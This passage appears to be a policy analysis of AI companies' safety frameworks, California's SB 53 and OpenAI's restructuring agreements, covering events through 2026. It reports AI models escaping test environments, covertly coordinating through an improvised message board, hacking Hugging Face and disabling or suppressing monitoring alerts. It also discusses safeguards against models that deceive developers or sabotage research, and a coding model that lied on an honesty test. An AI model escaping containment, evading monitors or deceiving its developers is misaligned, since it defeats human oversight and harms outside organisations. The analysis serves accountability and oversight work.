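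The delay was short and smaller-scale research continued, so it was far from the full pause that critics thought Anthropic had promised. Still, the company had decided to slow down without waiting for its rivals, nine months after arguing that it could not commit to doing so. Publicity may have influenced that decision, but it had not led to a new rule. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December, and version 3.4 was still current.

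## 2026: safety frameworks become enforceable in California

Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was voluntary, so no official could enforce it. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate, less demanding document to satisfy the law and kept their better-known policies voluntary. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it, but no penalty is known to have followed.

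### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading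 control.

The legislature let companies decide the substance of their frameworks. It listed ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the internal use of models, and required each developer to describe how it "approaches" them. A company could arguably cover outside assessment by writing that it might consult outsiders. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

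SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks, either. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that fails to follow its framework has no such exemption.

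The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog or journalist who finds a breach can therefore only publish it or report it to the attorney general's office. The law's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general but not to journalists.

Late amendments weakened the law considerably. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed the requirement to publish assessments of internally used models. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

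### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. Within days the Midas Project, which had helped organise the August 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring, accused the company of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53.

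The dispute was about misalignment, the possibility that a model works against its developer's intentions. The Preparedness Framework calls for protections against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

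OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports much of the complaint's factual account. It describes a system that monitored internal use of the model but reviewed activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way its standard for internal deployment would require, but argued that the standard did not apply. It wrote that the standard was meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

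| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | A High cyber rating | A High cyber rating together with long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex trigger them? | Yes | No, because it had not demonstrated long-range autonomy |

In the report it published with the model, OpenAI conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High rating was enough, and it promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project's public complaint came later, so it can't have prompted the concession.

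OpenAI's rule makes some sense as policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plans after an hour is less likely to sabotage a company from within. OpenAI also said its monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, and several people who read the text closely found it unambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode said so publicly. According to Gallagher's account of the case for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so did Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler.

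Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also used a different burden of proof for each condition. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the autonomy condition as unmet because it had no evidence that the model met it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

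The same system card contained some evidence of autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on difficult hacking tasks and found it still producing new results after "tens of hours of analysis". OpenAI never defined long-range autonomy precisely enough to settle whether that counts. The Midas Project also said that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

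A court would also have to decide who should benefit from unclear wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the same principle would suit a framework that a company writes for itself. Otherwise, SB 53 would reward companies for unclear drafting. But a judge may hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was genuinely in doubt.

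The Midas Project found similar problems at other companies. In February Google released an upgrade to its Gemini 3 Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then said it had run additional ones. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A numerical limit like xAI's would be much easier to enforce than OpenAI's clause, so companies have a reason to avoid writing one.

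### What the attorney general did

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. The office may have investigated and found nothing, or it may still be investigating. By 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, but his remark is too general to show whether the office was investigating this complaint.

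OpenAI promised clearer wording, but the clause does not seem to have changed. The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the suit could still rely on SB 53. But the older laws suited the case better because they allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. Gallagher doubted that such fines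 would deter a company valued at $730 billion.

The lawsuit still relies on OpenAI's own documents. Bonta alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring. This indirect way of enforcing a company's policies existed before SB 53. The allegations are unproven. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations by answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoenas has that much trouble getting evidence, a watchdog relying on published reports will miss most breaches that a company does not admit to.

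### The companies' separate documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under the law and said the RSP would remain "our voluntary safety policy". In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. About two months later, it openly abandoned its commitment to pause, which was in the RSP and not in the framework it had designated under the law.

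OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that went beyond the law. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's SB 53 framework, so this is the document OpenAI must follow or face a fine.

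The table compares the two, drawing partly on an analysis by Not For Private Gain (2026).

| Matter | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI stops further development of a model that reaches Critical capability | No explicit duty to stop development; OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
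| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Internal use | Covers models deployed inside the company | Covers mainly external deployment, and internal use "in some cases" where a model might evade oversight |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform decisions "as available and appropriate" |

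The weaker treatment of internal use matters most, because a developer uses its most advanced models internally before it releases them. The second of the new framework's three cyber risk tiers closely matches the old definition of High capability, but reaching it triggers no specific safeguard against misalignment. OpenAI now assesses "loss of control" as a separate category, based on a model's autonomy and ability to deceive, and calls most of that category's tiers exploratory. If this document had been in force in February, the Midas Project would have had no comparable clause to cite in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

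The new document is broader in a few respects. It covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI probably added this category to satisfy the European code. The new document also omits the Preparedness Framework's clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without them. However, OpenAI has little need for that clause because it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

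### Weaker text or necessary flexibility

Critics believe the companies put their weakest promises in the documents that are legally enforceable. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and doubts that OpenAI remains committed to whatever that document omits. Gallagher similarly says Anthropic's framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. In his October list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, Calvin objects that the framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", as quoted by Mowshowitz.

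According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. A company can't predict which tests and safeguards will make sense in two years, and it would make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine. Strict rules can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky has written that the old RSP created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had given in to it. A fine would add to that pressure. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees the law's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards.

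These are good reasons for a company to have two documents, but they don't explain why OpenAI promised so little in the legal one. It could have put the promises it was confident of keeping into the enforceable text. Instead, it wrote that it "may" seek outside testing, which kept its right to stop. A duty to seek such testing for major models would have changed little about what OpenAI was already doing, since government testers in the United States and Britain examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release.

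The critics' argument also has limits. Even if Anthropic had put its promise to pause in its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the company to delete the promise if it published its reasons. Having separate documents matters most when a company breaks a rule it hasn't yet changed, as the Midas Project thought OpenAI had done. SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policies, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could sue, though he would have to overcome the good-faith exemption.

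The February complaint probably did not cause OpenAI to write its new framework. Anthropic had written a new one before anyone had complained under SB 53, and both companies had new laws to comply with. But once a regulator can enforce a document, the company that writes it has a strong reason to promise less. This is a problem for the enforcement claim, which depends on companies continuing to write down promises that critics can use.

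### OpenAI's two requests for stricter rules

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards, tighten its Preparedness Framework to match and slow its training in the meantime. The announcement followed the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to tighten the law.

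The update to OpenAI's safety framework was already late. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to review the document at least once a year and update it before any model reached Critical capability. The version in force therefore had no specific safeguards for such a model. By early September, OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical and restarted its largest training run without publishing the update. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the company had paused some of its work on Astra, but objected that it was improvising safeguards that the framework should have set out beforehand. No updated framework is known to have appeared by early December.

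On 21 August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor such models for attempts to breach another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

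SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which the company disclosed voluntarily. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, partly because of late amendments. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

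OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so some observers doubted its motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He added that the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. However, the heaviest duties under the existing law fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The same limit on the new duties would protect most start-ups.

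Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was more critical, writing that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment is known to have passed.

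Without waiting for the legislature, OpenAI could have amended its Frontier Governance Framework to require monitoring of models in training, and SB 53 would then have made that requirement enforceable. OpenAI would have carried the burden alone, the same objection Anthropic raised to pausing alone, but OpenAI had already said it was strengthening its safeguards.

### Which promises the law now covers

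| Promise | Who can enforce it by law |
|---|---|
| To follow the SB 53 framework | California's attorney general |
| To publish changes to that framework, with reasons | California's attorney general |
| Not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or its management | California's attorney general, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical capability | Nobody under SB 53, unless OpenAI makes a misleading statement about it |
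| Anthropic's remaining duties to delay under the RSP | Nobody under SB 53, unless Anthropic makes a misleading statement about them |
| To keep either company's voluntary policy as strong as it is now | Nobody under SB 53 |

An outside writer who wants an official to act therefore has to check which document a promise is in. The legal frameworks are harder to use because words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave most decisions to the company. The ban on misleading statements may be more useful, since a writer can compare a company's assurances with its system cards, incident reports and evaluators' findings without having to prove that the company broke a particular rule. OpenAI avoided the most obvious contradiction of this kind with GPT-5.3-Codex by admitting in the system card that its monitoring fell short of its standard for internal deployment. That admission made it harder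 to accuse OpenAI of deception but gave the Midas Project much of its evidence.

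## October 2025 to December 2026: holding OpenAI to its agreement

Besides SB 53, California had the restructuring agreements that OpenAI accepted in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both promised to police them. California's Rob Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Over the next year, two groups of critics compared OpenAI's conduct with the agreements, but they could confirm only a few of the terms because most of the evidence was private. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under two general state laws.

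### Five indicators for the first year

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain published five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. Some went beyond what the agreements required.

| Indicator | What the agreements require | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart | Annual training | OpenAI has not explained how they do it |
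| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | A second nonprofit-only director within a year | OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 |
| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | Nothing | None by September 2026 |
| Staff and experts for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Reasonable resources for the nonprofit as a whole | No dedicated staff publicly known by September 2026 |
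| More openness with the public | A report at least once a year | No report is known to have appeared |

The group also hoped the attorneys general would require the SSC to document its reasons for important decisions when it made them, and such records would have been useful within months.

The other monitor was EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups that had petitioned Bonta in April 2025. Two of its members, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to the coalition's public records request. Their article came out on 22 July, one day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so the investigation had probably begun over something else.

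### What the Musk trial revealed

The best public evidence about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee came from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its questions before a final review had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

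This sworn testimony shows that the SSC has done more than approve whatever it receives. But outsiders do not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The delays may predate the agreements, because the committee had held this power since 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

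Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was a fair answer about research staff, but as a description of the structure it left out the committee that the agreements put in charge of supervising the PBC's safety decisions.

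On 6 May, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence emerging in the ongoing trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He is not known to have reopened it.

Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. He lost on 18 May, after the jury deliberated for about two hours. The nine jurors found unanimously that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

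Such deadlines usually run from when a claimant knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. Musk sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary. Because he was too late, the court never decided whether his early dealings with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had later violated it. The verdict therefore neither supports nor undermines the critics' reading of OpenAI's charitable duties. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and their powers did not depend on its result.

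### The Hugging Face attack and the SSC

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the agreements because it followed a series of decisions about safety, the one area in which the mission still takes priority over profit. On 12 May, agents that OpenAI was supposed to be keeping isolated from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then joined the attack, which lasted a weekend, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

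The SSC's best-known power, to halt a model's release, was of little use here because the harm came from testing. But the SSC also oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and it can require "mitigation measures". That term would cover an order to run such tests only on sealed networks, or only with live monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

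It is harder to say whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to resume testing on 7 July, because the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval is not public. The committee's few part-time directors could hardly approve every evaluation, but they could approve the rules for the most dangerous ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they did.

The rule that only the mission counts also has a gap, because it binds directors, and the people who let the tests continue were probably engineers and managers. If nobody brought the question to a director, the rule may never have applied, and OpenAI could have taken serious risks without breaching it. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this term. That is reasonable as a warning, but the attack is evidence of poor precautions, not of any director putting shareholders ahead of the mission.

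Almost nothing is known about what the SSC did. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If the members knew and did nothing, the nonprofit needs different members on the committee. If nobody told them, it needs a reporting rule, which would be much easier to write into an agreement.

### The September assessment and the October report card

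Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September. It goes through 20 terms of the agreements.

| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Charter still published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
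| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the PBC's board |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; annual report |

The group could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the terms. It presumed compliance with eight more mainly because it had seen no sign of a breach. Outsiders can check whether the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but they can't observe meetings with Bonta's staff.

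The finding about the SSC's staff has the same limitation. The PBC must supply the nonprofit with people and resources free of charge, under a contract that is also unpublished. The group found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had started hiring in March 2026, but for grantmaking and general operations. OpenAI may have lent the committee some of the PBC's employees without announcing it. That would help with the workload, but those employees would be reviewing their own managers' decisions.

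When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, after which nine of the nonprofit's ten directors served on both. Christiano's appointment changed that to nine of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, which the coalition published in October, concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

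The report card also lists directors' outside interests. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held equity. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The coalition calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A director's stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI overpaid. OpenAI may also be complying with the letter of the agreements, since Altman is the only director who works for the company and the PBC's board itself decides who else is independent. But most of these directors already have to serve both the nonprofit and the PBC, and personal investments make it even harder to know whose interests a vote served.

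OpenAI has responded to concerns about oversight mainly by bringing in outsiders. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on its premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They may well detect technical failures that part-time directors would miss, but the announced evaluations do not appear to cover the nonprofit's board.

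### Why OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback. OpenAI put him on the nonprofit's board on 9 September, seven weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was another seven weeks away. Days before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that the board still had no second nonprofit-only director.

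The deadline is enough to explain why OpenAI filled the seat and why Christiano stayed off the PBC's board, but not why OpenAI chose him. The agreements did not require expertise, and OpenAI could have complied by moving one of its two new finance executives off the PBC's board.

The September complaint probably didn't prompt the appointment, since companies seldom find, vet and appoint a director within nine days. The group's earlier writing is more likely to have influenced it. In November 2025 the group had asked for a director with expertise relevant to safety and security decisions, and Christiano fits that description closely. But OpenAI could have reached the same idea by itself, since a nonprofit whose main remaining power concerns safety has an obvious use for a safety expert.

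The attack left enough time for a search and gave OpenAI a strong reason to choose someone critics would respect. The report card calls the appointment closer to a public relations move than to proactive governance. It also says OpenAI acted at the last minute, which is ungenerous given that seven weeks were left. Most likely, the agreements created the seat and the scandal influenced who filled it, or how soon. Knowing when OpenAI first approached Christiano would help settle this. If it was before July, the attack can't have been the reason for choosing him.

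The appointment still gives some support to the enforcement claim, because a written term with a deadline led to a result that critics could check. But the term came from the attorneys general, and OpenAI might have met it without any outside monitoring.

### The annual report and the word "safely"

OpenAI had also promised to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due that autumn. No report is known to have appeared by early December 2026. If the year runs from 28 October 2025, when the restructuring closed, the report is more than five weeks late. OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover a full year and may therefore be published some time after that year ends.

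Not For Private Gain had suggested eight topics for the report. It asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the SSC had used its powers and how the SSC learned of incidents. It also asked whether the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and the SSC's contract would survive a stock market listing, for which OpenAI has filed initial paperwork.

EyesOnOpenAI took that last concern to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It wants the regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks in its governance. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board, because its Class N shares are separate. Investors and the public both need to know what power the nonprofit has over safety, since investors worry that it will use that power and the coalition worries that it won't.

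OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as part of a pattern that includes dissolving four safety-focused teams in roughly two years. By June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda described the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (OpenAI, 2026).

The deletion matters less legally than it might seem. The wording without "safely" matches the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's certificate as amended in 2020, so the enforceable text had lacked the word for years before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with the term that keeps the nonprofit's mission unchanged. The restructuring also added an explicit rule about safety decisions to the PBC's certificate, which matters more than one word in a mission statement. Still, critics lost a word they could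 quote, and OpenAI chose to drop it while telling two attorneys general that it took safety seriously. None of the 20 terms requires the company to keep any particular safety team.

### California's lawsuit

The first officials to act were fifteen attorneys general from states with no part in the agreements, who wrote to Altman on 3 August 2026 (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They based their account of the attack largely on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. The letter is good evidence that public reporting alerts officials, though Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the FBI.

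Bonta announced a formal investigation soon afterwards and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

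Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's complaint names both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants and pleads two laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public, even if nobody intended to deceive.
- Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is such a condition.

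OpenAI's public statements about safety are central to the allegation that it misled people. Bonta contrasts its assurances with the weeks in which OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The restructuring agreement does not appear among the legal grounds on the complaint's first page, or in the opening paragraphs that summarise the case. Bonta negotiated the agreement and OpenAI signed it, but it is evidently not the main basis for his case. He could use it as supporting evidence.

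He had good practical reasons to prefer the older laws. To prove a breach of the rule on safety decisions, he would have to find out what the directors considered, and he says OpenAI has given him very little in response to his subpoenas. The agreement also leaves "safety and security" partly undefined. For a claim that OpenAI misled the public, he can start with public statements. He is seeking civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges.

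This resembles the enforcement claim in that Bonta is holding OpenAI to its own statements. But those statements are mostly general assurances to the public, rather than the detailed terms that the two groups had spent a year monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to restrain models during tests. But a common practice can still be dangerous, and OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious.

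Pusateri also pointed to the detailed reports that OpenAI had published since July. Bonta used some of that material against the company, citing its October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company whose disclosures are quoted in a complaint may publish less next time, which would leave outside monitors with less information. The agreement's annual report could reduce this problem because OpenAI must publish it, but OpenAI decides what goes into it.

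Bonta named the nonprofit as a defendant, treating it as partly responsible for the business it is meant to supervise. That is consistent with the reasoning behind the agreement, but it could be awkward, because any penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

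## Does public writing work mainly by enforcing existing documents?

Contrary to the enforcement claim, critics in the main episodes since 2018 succeeded more often when they had no written company promise to quote. Companies changed their documents in all five cases where critics could cite only general values or outside rules. In the eight cases where critics could cite a company's own commitment, the company kept or restored it only once, when OpenAI left its nonprofit in control.

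In the table, the cost is what the company would have given up by meeting the critics' main demand.

| Document | Earlier text critics cited | Who could compel a change | Cost | Time to a result | Change in the text | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | A company motto | Nobody | Some military work | About two months | New pledge on weapons and surveillance | Until February 2025 |
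| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | General values only | Former employees, in court | Low, except for share sales | Six days; a month for share sales | No threat to vested equity; most non-disparagement terms gone | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2024 | The 2023 pledge | Nobody | High | No result | None | Pledge not restored |
| OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, 2024 | A federal rule | The SEC, on reports to it | Low | About four months | First published policy | Yes; OpenAI expanded it in 2026 |
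| Anthropic's clause on safety criticism, 2024 | General values only | Nobody | Low | About three and a half months | New promise in the RSP | Yes |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2025 | Charitable purpose in the certificate | Two attorneys general | High | About four months | Control kept in a weaker form; new rule on safety decisions | Yes, so far |
| OpenAI's profit caps, 2025 | The existing structure and Altman's testimony | The same two officials | Very high | No result | Caps removed | Caps not restored |
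| Google's AI Principles, 2025 | The 2018 pledge | Nobody | Possible military and security work | No result | None | Pledge not restored |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | The 2023 framework | Nobody | Less freedom to respond to competitors | No result | None | Clause still in force |
| Google's safety reporting, 2025 | The Seoul commitments | Nobody | Low for one report, higher for a timeline | No written result | None | Not applicable |
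| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | None | Nobody had yet acted | Low | Before publication | Passages on romance with children deleted | Unknown; the new version is secret |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | The previous RSP | Nobody | High | Five weeks, for a clarification | Confirmation that Anthropic may pause | Promise not restored |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards, 2026 | The Preparedness Framework | California's attorney general | Unclear | No result | None known | Not applicable |

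These counts make the claim look weaker than it is, because failed demands for new text rarely become well known. For example, the "right to warn" signatories won no clear protection for last-resort disclosures, and PauseAI did not get a fixed timeline for Google's safety reports. A list of every demand would include many more such failures.

How much a company stood to lose explains the results better than whether an earlier text existed. In four of the five changes made without such a text, the company gave up little, and in 2018 Google probably gained more from calming its staff than it lost in military contracts. Most of the failed demands would have lost the company money or limited its freedom to compete. But a concession can easily seem minor once a company has made it. OpenAI had kept its exit clause for five years, so it presumably saw some value in it. A fairer test would estimate,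 before anyone knew the company's answer, how much it would lose by meeting each demand.

### What an earlier text gives a critic

Weighting the cases by importance strengthens the enforcement claim. OpenAI's largest concession in the table was keeping the nonprofit in control, and this was the only case where critics could cite a legally binding purpose that two officials were able and willing to enforce. No demand for wholly new text led to a comparable concession.

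When a company has made a written promise, critics also do not have to persuade people that the rule is good, which is the hardest part of an argument. They only need to show that the company adopted the rule and is not following it. Journalists can report that contradiction as a fact without taking sides on AI policy.

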